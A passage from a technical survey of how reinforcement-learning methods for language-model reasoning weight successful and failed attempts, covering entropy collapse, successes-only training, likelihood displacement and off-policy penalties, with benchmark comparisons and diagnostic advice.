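Entropy collapsed when successes dominated. Correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, so strengthening them concentrates probability on a narrow set of texts. Across methods, the policy's entropy closely followed the ratio (m_S × p) / (m_F × (1 − p)), where p is the solve rate. For balanced methods, this ratio rises from 0.43 at a solve rate of 0.3 to 1 at a solve rate of 0.5. A weighting that preserves variety early in training may therefore stop doing so as the model improves. The measurements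 are better evidence than the theory, because one term in the paper's formula for the change in entropy has the opposite sign from what its explanation requires.

### When failures dominate

Giving failures more weight kept entropy high and brought fast early progress, but the progress didn't last. Decugis and colleagues looked for the reason in the output head, the last matrix of the network. It multiplies the hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training changes this matrix by

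ΔW = Σ A × v × hᵀ

summed over all the tokens in the attempts. A is the advantage, h is the hidden state, and v is the vector of score changes, which is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, minus their probabilities.

If all the hidden states pointed in one direction, the sum would be a rank-one matrix. Such a change can respond to only one feature of the text, and always with the same pattern of higher and lower scores. Real hidden states have a common part and an individual part. Suppose a hundred failures each have a common part of size 1 and an individual part of size 1, with the individual parts in unrelated directions. The common parts add up to 100, while the individual parts mostly cancel and add up to about 10. The common direction then accounts for 99% of the squared size of the change.

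Successes lose less this way because their individual parts resemble one another. Decugis and colleagues found that the individual parts of hidden states were two to four times as strongly correlated among successes as among failures. *RLCSD* (2026) also reports that correct solutions converge on a few standard strategies, while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

At 7 billion parameters, the largest single component made up 78% and 96% of the change in the output head in two runs that gave failures more weight, compared with about 62% under balanced training. This component had mainly learned to avoid tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese or Arabic text, which helps at first but does not teach the model to solve harder problems. When the researchers repeatedly reset the last four layers towards their starting values, the model trained with more weight on failures lost most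 of its gains, while the resets helped balanced training.

The effect was weaker at 32 billion parameters, where the figures were 46% and 2%. Model size may not be the only reason, because the run that favoured failures used δ = 0.8 at this size, compared with 0.3 or 0.5 at the smaller size.

Decugis and colleagues argue that near rank-one updates make a model generalise worse, but this is also less clear. With the weight on failures doubled, the 7B model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, which it had not trained for, was 43.1%, compared with 37.9% for GRPO. Its pass@100 was lower, at 79.2% compared with 81.4%. These differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty. The evidence that the model's answers became less varied is more consistent, since pass@100 also fell on the 2025 AIME and on programming problems.

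### A schedule for the balance

The schedule that Decugis and colleagues propose, FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy), adjusts two settings during training. For rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are

success: (1 − mean)^(α − 1) × (1 − mean)

failure: (1 − mean)^(α − 1) × (0 − mean) / δ

A higher α gives hard problems more weight. With α = 3 and δ = 1, the successes and the failures each have a total weight of 0.84 in a group with two successes in eight, and 0.09 in a group with six. Under Dr. GRPO, the total is 1.5 in both groups. The formula α = 3(1 − p) / (2p), limited to values between 1 and 3, sets α from a running average of the solve rate p. α is 3 at a solve rate of 0.3, 1.5 at 0.5, and 1 from 0.6 upwards, so the extra weight on hard problems shrinks as the model improves.

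The other setting is δ = 1 + H − H*, limited to values between 0.3 and 1. H is a running average of the entropy, and H* is a target of about half the starting entropy. While entropy is above the target, successes and failures stay balanced. If entropy drops 0.2 below the target, δ becomes 0.8 and failures count 1.25 times as much, which slows the loss of entropy.

These are the results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, in percent:

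| Training | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: pass@100 | 32B: pass@1 | 32B: pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures doubled (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Fixed focus on hard problems (α = 2) | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE reached its best pass@1 about 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting at 7B, and 2,000 steps earlier at 32B. At 7B, α = 2 with a constant balance achieved nearly the same gain in pass@1, so most of the gain came from the focus on hard problems. Adjusting the balance mattered more for variety, and entropy collapsed when the balance was not adjusted. At 32B, FADE's pass@1 is about one point higher than GRPO's, which is within the uncertainty.

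On the AIME, a simpler rule did better than FADE with a 32B model. It used fixed masses of p(1 − p)² for successes and p²(1 − p) for failures, so that successes count most on hard problems and failures most on easy ones. Its pass@1 on the 2024 test was 70.3%, compared with 64.6% for FADE and 58.4% for GRPO. *Beyond Variance* (2026) applies the same idea to training with very few problems. It pairs a problem the model rarely solves with one it rarely fails, so that every update contains an informative success and an informative failure.

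### Whether the studies conflict

The studies differ in almost everything apart from the question:

| Study | Starting models | Tasks | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Two Qwen models with strong mathematics | 7,500 mathematics problems | Failures-only training declined after hundreds of updates |
| Tang and colleagues | One mathematics model, one general model, one distilled model | A larger and harder mathematics set | 300 rounds of 16 updates |
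| Decugis and colleagues | Two models that already wrote long reasoning | 25,000 programming problems | Tens of thousands of steps, with a learning rate at least five times lower |

Zhu et al. and Tang et al. both found that training on failures alone improves scores and preserves entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model they both tested. They disagree about how far this result extends. Training length may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhu et al. themselves saw results from failures-only training eventually decline. Tang et al. also made sixteen updates on each batch of attempts, while Zhu et al. made four. The later updates use attempts from a slightly outdated policy, which makes lowering the probability of failed attempts riskier. This is one reason some methods lower the baseline for old data.

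The starting model matters too. Xu and colleagues argue that learning from failures works by elimination, so the model must already give right answers a reasonable probability. This is consistent with the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base, but it doesn't explain why training only on failures damaged the distilled model, which was the strongest of the three at the start.

Studies disagree about how extra weight on failures affects variety. Zhu and colleagues found that it preserved or raised pass@256, while Decugis and colleagues found that it lowered pass@100. The remedies also use different timing. A3PO emphasises failures early and then stops, while FADE starts with a balance and emphasises failures once entropy has fallen. No study varied the model, the task and the length of training separately, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement. Decugis and colleagues did test a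 version of FADE with a fixed timetable, and it preserved less variety than the version that responded to measured entropy and solve rates. This suggests that it is better to adjust the balance to the model's measured behaviour than to copy another project's timetable.

### Plausible failures teach more

The methods so far penalize every failure on a problem equally, whether the solution breaks off in the middle or applies a slightly wrong theorem. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether convincing mistakes are more useful for training in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*.

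They first trained a model to produce convincing wrong solutions, using GRPO with the usual reward reversed. A well-formed solution with a wrong answer earned at least 1, plus a bonus based on how sound two other models rated it. A right answer earned only a small reward for clear reasoning, and a badly formatted one earned −1. Without the format rule, the model could have earned the reward for a wrong answer simply by leaving the answer out. In one example, the grading model scored a convincing wrong solution at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary failure at −3.13. The convincing failures mostly contained wrong facts or theorems within coherent reasoning, whereas the ordinary ones contained obvious logical errors.

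Di and colleagues then took models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them further on pairs of one right and one wrong solution. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | After reinforcement learning | Plus ordinary failures | Plus plausible failures |
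|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible failures produced higher scores than training on ordinary ones for every model, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The gain over stopping after reinforcement learning was about half a point or less, and scores fell on several individual benchmarks. The experiment used fixed pairs of texts, with the wrong ones taken from a different model, so it does not establish that plausible failures matter as much when a model learns from its own attempts.

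*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) gives evidence that well-designed wrong options substantially improve the results of reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, because they act as mistakes that are hard to tell from the correct answer.

A plausible failure may be more useful for training than an obviously wrong one because it shares most of its steps with the successes. In a balanced update, the shared steps cancel and the remaining difference is concentrated on the mistake. An attempt that went wrong from the first line differs from a success everywhere, so comparing them gives little information about which difference mattered. *RLCSD* measured a related problem in a method that scores each attempt by comparing it with known right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solution contained a very different error from the failed attempt, 51% of failed attempts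 got a signal with the wrong sign, which encouraged them. Averaging over several wrong solutions reduced this to below 8%.

### Warning signs and adjustments

Average reward can rise while the model's answers become less varied, so it is not enough on its own to detect an imbalance. A designer should also track entropy, answer length and pass@k on problems outside the training set, and read some of the answers.

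| Warning sign | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls fast, and pass@k for large k drops below the starting model's | Successes dominate | Halve the advantages of successes, or reduce them on easy problems only |
| Solutions shrink to a bare answer | The model is rewarded for lucky guesses and not penalised for wrong ones | Bring failures back into the update |
| Answers grow longer and contain stray characters or other languages | Failures dominate | Give successes more weight, and return to a checkpoint from before the damage |
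| The generating and training programs disagree more and more about probabilities | Extra weight on failures has lasted too long | Let the extra weight fade to 1 |
| Fast early gains stall, pass@100 falls, and the weight changes concentrate in the output head | Near rank-one updates | Return to equal masses |

Changing the weights also changes the size of the updates, and smaller updates reduce entropy more slowly. One weighting that Decugis and colleagues tested produced gradients only 4% as large as GRPO's. They therefore adjusted the learning rate for each method before comparing entropy. Without this adjustment, a method can appear to preserve variety only because the model has learned less.

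The designer also has to decide what to do when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO ignores such groups. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each failed attempt a base advantage of −1, adjusted according to entropy, so that hard problems still contribute. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learns from failures alone, but penalises them only if the same group contains accepted attempts, and more strongly the more of them there are. It is meant for checkers that can reliably show that an answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. The penalty also weakens once a failed answer has become less likely than it was under a reference model. The example of "12 − 5" supports this more cautious choice, because if the model never writes "7", penalising "2" mostly strengthens "6".

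## Training on successes alone

The simplest way to handle failures is to discard them. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training only on successes raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. Designers still often train this way because it needs neither a baseline nor a critic.

### The procedure and where it came from

One round has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
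2. A checker marks each attempt, and the designer discards the failures.
3. The designer trains the model on the successes as if they were textbook solutions, raising the sum of log π(attempt | problem) over all of them.
4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the next round begins.

In the running example, training makes the two successes more likely and doesn't use the six failures. If all eight attempts fail, that round of training doesn't use the problem. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. The paper traces it to expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a fast game player learned to imitate a slower and stronger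 one.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote one solution to each question, and the researchers trained it on the solutions that ended in the right answer. In each round, they retrained the original model on the newest solutions to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

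Progress stopped once the model solved no new problems. For each failed problem, Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. This added harder problems to the training set. But in preliminary tests by Yao and colleagues, models given the answer often wrote faulty reasoning and still stated the right answer.

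*RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop to train a chatbot on human preferences. A second model scored K replies to each prompt, and the chatbot trained on the best one. Only the ranking matters, so rewards of 10 and 9 have the same effect as 1 and 0. RAFT also needed less memory than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard method then, because it could load one model at a time, while PPO needed four loaded at once.

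Developers now also use the procedure between stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. The model's developers sampled four attempts per question from a version already trained with reinforcement learning, kept about a million solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on them. They then began a second stage of reinforcement learning.

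### Why failures decline without a penalty

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it takes a shortcut that gives the wrong answer. If each method is an action with its own softmax score, a REINFORCE update with a step size of 1 after one success by algebra changes the probabilities to 59% for algebra, 9% for geometry and 32% for the shortcut. The shortcut loses almost half its probability without any penalty, and the chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 68%.

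Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, call this effect an **implicit negative gradient**. They prove that, apart from a small entropy term, training on successes lowers each wrong answer's score in proportion to its probability, so common mistakes lose the most. The proof relies only on the wrong answer's absence from the training set, so a right answer that the model happened not to write loses probability in the same way, as geometry does in the example.

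In principle, training on successes doesn't have to reduce variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that training on successes from a fixed model moves the policy towards that model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. In the example, this target is 75% algebra and 25% geometry, the same three-to-one ratio as before. But a real round has only a few attempts per problem. If two succeed, there is a 56% chance that both use algebra, and training on them then makes geometry rarer. The next round samples from this narrower policy.

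Penalising the shortcut would instead have raised geometry from 10% to 12% along with algebra. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average REINFORCE update, so the faster loss of variety must come from chance in small batches and from repeated updates on the same attempts. Chung and colleagues saw the effect of chance in their bandit experiments, where low baselines made agents repeat whatever they had tried.

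Successes also come mostly from easy problems. With eight attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven solutions on average, and one it solves 5% of the time yields 0.4. Yao and colleagues instead vary the number of attempts per problem according to how often the model succeeds and how large the gradients are. Training converged two to four times as fast as with ordinary RAFT.

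### How close it comes to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with methods that also use failures. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each round took 1,024 problems, with four attempts at each, and the researchers tuned every method separately. These are the average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent, each based on 16 attempts per problem:

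| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ uses only successes, yet it came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. It differs from RAFT in borrowing GRPO's cap on the ratio s between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, it maximises

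min(s, 1 + ε)

in place of the log-probability, with ε = 0.2. The cap is essential. When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio without it, the model did worse than with plain RAFT. The gradient of s is s × ∇ log π, so without a cap, the more a token's probability has risen, the harder the next update pushes it up.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 rounds its progress slowed sharply and GRPO overtook it. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. To test whether the loss of entropy was responsible, Xiong and colleagues raised the cap from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. Entropy became more stable and later results improved, so low entropy was probably at least part of the cause.

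### Problems with only failed attempts

On the Llama model, REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 did worse than plain RAFT, so using the failures made training worse. Xiong and colleagues looked for the reason by changing one thing at a time on this model:

| Change to REINFORCE | Effect on training reward |
|---|---|
| Drop problems on which every attempt failed | Large gain |
| Drop problems on which every attempt succeeded | Little change |
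| Drop both kinds | Slightly better still, with steadier entropy |
| Drop both kinds and divide by the standard deviation | Little further gain |
| Subtract the group's mean reward | No gain, and the policy moved further from the starting model |

Without a baseline, a group of failures only makes those attempts less likely, and such groups are common for a weak model. The Llama model's average solve rate on the benchmarks before training was 0.13. At that rate, 57% of groups of four attempts would contain only failures.

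Reinforce-Rej, the last row of the score table, drops both groups with only successes and groups with only failures. It still gives −1 to failures in mixed groups, and it matched GRPO while keeping the policy closer to the original model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores groups with only failures.

The direct comparison is good evidence that all-failure groups harm REINFORCE when it has no baseline, but it doesn't fully explain why GRPO works better. Subtracting the mean reward also cancels these groups, so it should have helped about as much as dropping them. In the paper's own results, it brought no gain.

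### Fresh attempts and familiar problems

The near-tie with GRPO depends on making new attempts in every round. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested training without them. Each problem involved filtering and transforming a range of integers, then calculating a result such as their sum. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 of these problems, of mixed difficulty, either with GRPO or on successes from a single round of sampling at the start. Both methods used 19,200 attempts, but Chaudhry tuned the settings only for the successes-only version.

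GRPO raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3% to 78.8%, while training on successes alone raised it only to 69.6%. Almost all of the difference came from hard problems, on which GRPO scored 58.0%, while no version trained on one round of successes scored above 29.7%, about the same as the untrained model. A third of the training problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 accepted attempts were on hard problems.

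Chaudhry also ran three rounds of successes-only training on 73 problems that the untrained model sometimes solved, with new attempts each round. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's use of failures, its 300 rounds of fresh attempts or its higher learning rate, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The comparison was inconclusive on problems longer than any in training, because GRPO's answers often hit the length limit.

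Familiarity with the task matters too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained models on successes only, on failures only, and on both, using DAPO. These are the scores in percent:

| Model and test | Before training | Both | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
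| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, which the Qwen model was already good at, training on successes alone or failures alone achieved almost the full gain from training on both. On the unfamiliar puzzles, successes alone achieved a little over half of the full gain, and failures alone achieved none. A rare success gives the model something specific to repeat, which a penalty doesn't.

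### The argument that failures are not worth penalising

Xu and Fang (revised October 2026) argue for leaving failures out of training even when they are available. A problem has far more wrong solutions than a model can ever sample, so training on the sampled failures penalises only a tiny fraction of them. A checker that gives every failure a 0 also scores a solution with a slip in the last line the same as nonsense.

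The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a model's failures are the mistakes it is likely to make, not a random selection from everything that could go wrong. They are therefore the mistakes most worth suppressing.

Their method, POPO (positive-only policy optimisation), adds four parts to keep training stable:

- **Weights:** each success counts in proportion to its probability, and the weights for a problem add up to 1. A problem with one success therefore counts as much as one with seven.
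- **A slow copy:** a second network follows the policy, moving 0.1% of the way towards it at each step.
- **A similarity penalty:** this replaces the KL penalty and keeps the policy's internal representations of successful solutions close to those of the slow copy.
- **An entropy bonus:** a small extra reward keeps the policy varied.

The weights reduce the bias towards easy problems, but they are larger for successes that are already more likely. Taken literally, the formula can produce extreme weights for long texts. If two solutions have 300 tokens each and the tokens in one are on average 1% less likely, that solution gets a weight of only 0.05.

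With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, POPO scored 36.67% on the 2025 AIME and GRPO scored 30.00%, a gap of two problems out of 30. DAPO scored 32.31%, a little over one problem behind POPO. POPO averaged 63.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for DAPO and 61.2% for GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, POPO and Dr. GRPO tied at 66.2%.

These are all pass@8 scores, so they don't show which method gives the best single answer. They are still encouraging, because training on successes usually does worst when the model gets several tries, and POPO seems to avoid much of that loss.

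The added parts may matter more than leaving out failures. Xu and Fang removed them one at a time when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on the 2025 AIME and an Olympiad benchmark. The full method scored 37.3%. Without the slow copy's gradual updates it scored 30.9%, and without the similarity penalty 31.7%, both below GRPO's 33.3%. Much of each drop comes from three AIME problems. Xu and Fang did not test GRPO with the same additions, so the comparison can't show that ignoring failures is better by itself.

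### When successes are enough

Training on successes alone is reasonable if the model already solves a fair share of the problems and makes new attempts throughout training. It suits a designer who needs one good answer more than a variety of approaches. It may also suit a short first stage, because RAFT++ was ahead of GRPO early in training.

The clearest sign that successes alone are no longer enough is that entropy settles at a low level and the reward flattens at the same time. Another sign is that the number of different problems solved at least once stops growing. The designer has to count problems rather than accepted attempts, because accepted attempts can keep accumulating on problems the model has already mastered.

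Gains from training on successes can also be superficial. In Chaudhry's experiment, one round of this training raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% when the model sampled its answers randomly, but hardly changed it when the model always chose its most likely next token. A control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy on sampled answers to 60.3%, so the gain from training on successes may have come mostly from better formatting.

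Reward curves can also hide lucky guesses. In the run where Tang and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B-Base turn to guessing, the reward dropped sharply at first but then recovered. A stricter filter can help. For the tool-using agent in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), attempts at multi-step questions had to include at least two tool calls, among other conditions, and only 221 of 1,320 attempts passed in the first round. *EpiCaR* (2026) warns that STaR-style training often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right, so confidence is worth checking too.

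A designer who sees these signs can bring failures back without switching to GRPO. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (2025) does this with negative-aware fine-tuning, which relies on the fact that a policy's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures. At a solve rate of 0.25, the mixture is

π_old = 0.25 × π_success + 0.75 × π_failure

The old policy is known, so a model of its successes also determines a model of its failures. A single network can therefore be trained on both kinds of attempt.

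## Preventing damage when failures are pushed down

Training on successes has little left to change once the model reproduces them, but training against a failure can keep lowering the failure's probability indefinitely. It can also lower the probability of good answers that resemble the failure.

### Why stored failures keep pushing

The logarithm of a probability can't rise above 0, its value when the probability is 1, but it has no lower limit. It is −2.3 at a probability of 0.1, −6.9 at 0.001 and −13.8 at one in a million.

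Penalising failures does little harm in on-policy training, because a policy that has learned to avoid an answer rarely produces it and so is rarely penalised for it again. The danger comes from stored attempts, which many projects use because fresh ones are slow or expensive. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards for writing code or using the web can take minutes or hours to arrive.

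Suppose an agent has two actions. One is a failure with a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.1, the other earns 0, and there is no baseline. By the softmax rule, each penalty lowers the failed action's score in proportion to 1 − π:

| Probability π of the failed action | Push from a stored copy, 1 − π | Average on-policy push, π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
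| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

As the action becomes rarer, the push from the stored copy grows slightly, while the average on-policy push shrinks ninetyfold. With a step size of 0.1, about 25 updates on the stored failure lower its probability from 0.1 to 0.001, and another 25 lower it below one in 100,000. An on-policy agent needs about 5,000 attempts to reach 0.001, because the algorithm can penalise the action only when the agent chooses it.

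*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows this damage in a language model, Llama 3 8B. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained it on this fixed collection with rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most answers lacked even the phrase "The answer is", which the checker needed.

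The push can be even stronger in robotics, where a policy often draws its actions, such as motor forces, from a bell curve. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push on the curve's centre grows in proportion to the centre's distance from the failed action. With a standard deviation of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each reuse of a failure increases that distance by 10%, so 25 reuses multiply it by almost 11.

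### Penalties that lower similar successes

Researchers first noticed the damage to good answers in DPO, which widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected text. The gap can widen even when both log-probabilities fall. If the preferred text's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected text's falls by 3, the gap grows by 2.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this **likelihood displacement** and showed that the lost probability can go to texts with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

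*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which penalizing a text that is already unlikely moves most of the freed probability to whatever was already most likely. Penalizing the rarest action in the first section's three-action table had the same effect. The paper's remedy is to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected text before DPO, so that the rejected text is no longer so unlikely.

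Displacement also happens in GRPO, even though GRPO trains on the model's own recent attempts. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) reset the model for each problem, made a single update on eight attempts at it, and measured how the log-probability of the successful attempts changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the successes became less likely on a significant share of the problems. With two small Qwen models, the log-probability of many successes rose very little. Setting the failures' advantages to zero often made the gains on the worst-affected problems several times as large.

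Most of the failures on those problems were nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. One problem in the study is to count the odd primes below 30. A failed attempt lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 when it picks out the odd ones, so it answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every line of this attempt, including the correct list of primes.

Comparing attempts within a group doesn't always protect correct steps. In the running example under Dr. GRPO, a correct step that appears in one success and five failures gets a total push of 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5 and becomes less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools. It finds that the harm is greater when the model's internal representations of failures and successes are similar, and when the failures were unlikely to begin with.

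Leaving the failures out would end this kind of displacement, but it can also lower accuracy. In full training runs by Deng and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on successes alone averaged 39.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for GRPO. On some problems, the successes gained more probability when the update included the failures than when it left them out.

### Sparing the correct parts of a failure

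A more precise remedy reduces the penalty only on tokens that would drag the successes down. In the network's output head, the effect of one token's update on another token has two factors:

⟨g₁, g₂⟩ = ⟨v₁, v₂⟩ × ⟨h₁, h₂⟩

As before, h is the hidden state and v is the vector of score changes. The product is large when the hidden states at both places are similar and the update would change the scores in a similar way.

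For each token of a failure, Deng and colleagues add up these products over all the tokens of the successes. If the sum exceeds a threshold, they multiply the token's penalty by a factor below 1. In the problem about primes, the tokens with reduced penalties included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Reducing the penalty on the same number of random tokens helped the successes much less.

This method beat GRPO's average score in all five comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, with a 3-billion-parameter model, came mostly from solving five more of the 40 problems on one competition test, and scores on two larger benchmarks fell. So the evidence that displacement happens is stronger than the evidence that preventing it improves accuracy.

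*ResRL* compares each failed token with the main patterns in the successes instead of with individual tokens. For each problem, it takes the hidden states of up to 4,096 tokens from successful attempts and finds the 64 directions in which they vary most. It then measures how much of a failed token's hidden state x, after normalisation, lies outside those directions:

R = ‖x − Px‖² / d

Px is the part of x that lies within the 64 directions, and d is the number of entries in x. A small R means that the successes contain something similar. The token's penalty is multiplied by

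ω = ξ + (1 − ξ) z

where z is R rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the problem, and ξ is the smallest weight allowed. With ξ = 0.2, for illustration, the failed tokens most like the successes keep 20% of their penalty and the least similar keep all of it. ResRL also multiplies the advantages of successes by 0.1, following Weighted-REINFORCE.

These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

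| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 35.9 | 35.2 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.1 | 56.2 | 45.8 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

Weighted-REINFORCE is the closest comparison to ResRL, since it also puts most of the weight on failures but doesn't spare any tokens from the penalty. ResRL scored 1.1 to 4.9 points higher. Its larger leads over GRPO and DAPO are harder to interpret. DAPO raised the 8B model's score by less than a point, and all the methods used the same hyperparameters, which may not have suited every method.

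With only 8 directions, ResRL misses much of what failures and successes share, and so penalises it. Training became unstable with 128 or more, when the directions also cover many of the mistakes.

Work on penalising only the wrong parts of a solution predates the current reasoning models. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied models that learned mathematics from machine-written solutions in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*. Training on more correct solutions sometimes brought no improvement or made the model worse, because it also learned irrelevant steps that happened to come before right answers. Adding incorrect solutions helped when the training signal reflected how much each step changed the chance of success. This helped about as much as using eight times as much synthetic data. GRPO has since made it routine to learn from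 failures, but it doesn't assign credit to individual steps, so training again penalises the good steps in failed solutions.

### Fading the push as a failure becomes unlikely

The clipping in PPO and GRPO already limits the push from stored failures. With the usual lower limit of 0.8 on the probability ratio, a token stored with probability 0.1 gets no further push down once its probability falls below 0.08. This prevents a runaway push but also stops useful learning early. In the GSM8K experiment, PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside the permitted range.

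Le Roux and colleagues let the penalty fade instead. Their method, TOPR, multiplies the updates by

success: 1

failure: min(π/μ, 1)

where μ is the probability of the whole attempt when the model wrote it, and π is its probability now. Attempts like this one appear in the stored data with frequency μ, so after weighting by π/μ they count as often as they would in fresh data. The stored failure in the two-action example then fades as it would on-policy.

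Successes keep their full weight so that their probability can recover. If a success's probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the same ratio would cut its update to 1% when a large update matters most. In the experiments, applying the ratio to successes too worked about as well when successes were plentiful but worse when they were scarce.

TOPR kept improving on GSM8K after plain REINFORCE had collapsed and PPO had stalled, and it almost doubled the model's pass@1 on MATH. Training on successes alone was stable but ended well below TOPR. In a harsher test, 60% of the attempts were failures and the researchers loosened the usual cap on gradient size. Ordinary importance sampling, which uses the ratio π/μ without a limit, raised the share of unusable answers from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

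The ratio is the product of all the tokens' ratios, so it depends heavily on the length of the answer. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% less likely, the failure's weight drops to 0.7%. Answers in these experiments had at most 512 tokens, but reasoning models often write many thousands, so the method might give almost no weight to most of their failures after a small change in the policy.

The technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), an open-weight model, describes a rule that avoids this by averaging over tokens. Training drops an attempt with a negative advantage if the average of log(μ/π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold. In the 500-token example the average is 0.01, and it would be the same for 5,000 tokens. Attempts with a positive advantage stay in the update however stale they are. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it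 would no longer make can mislead it. The rule stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs. It uses the probabilities that the generating program recorded, so it also catches discrepancies between the generating and training programs.

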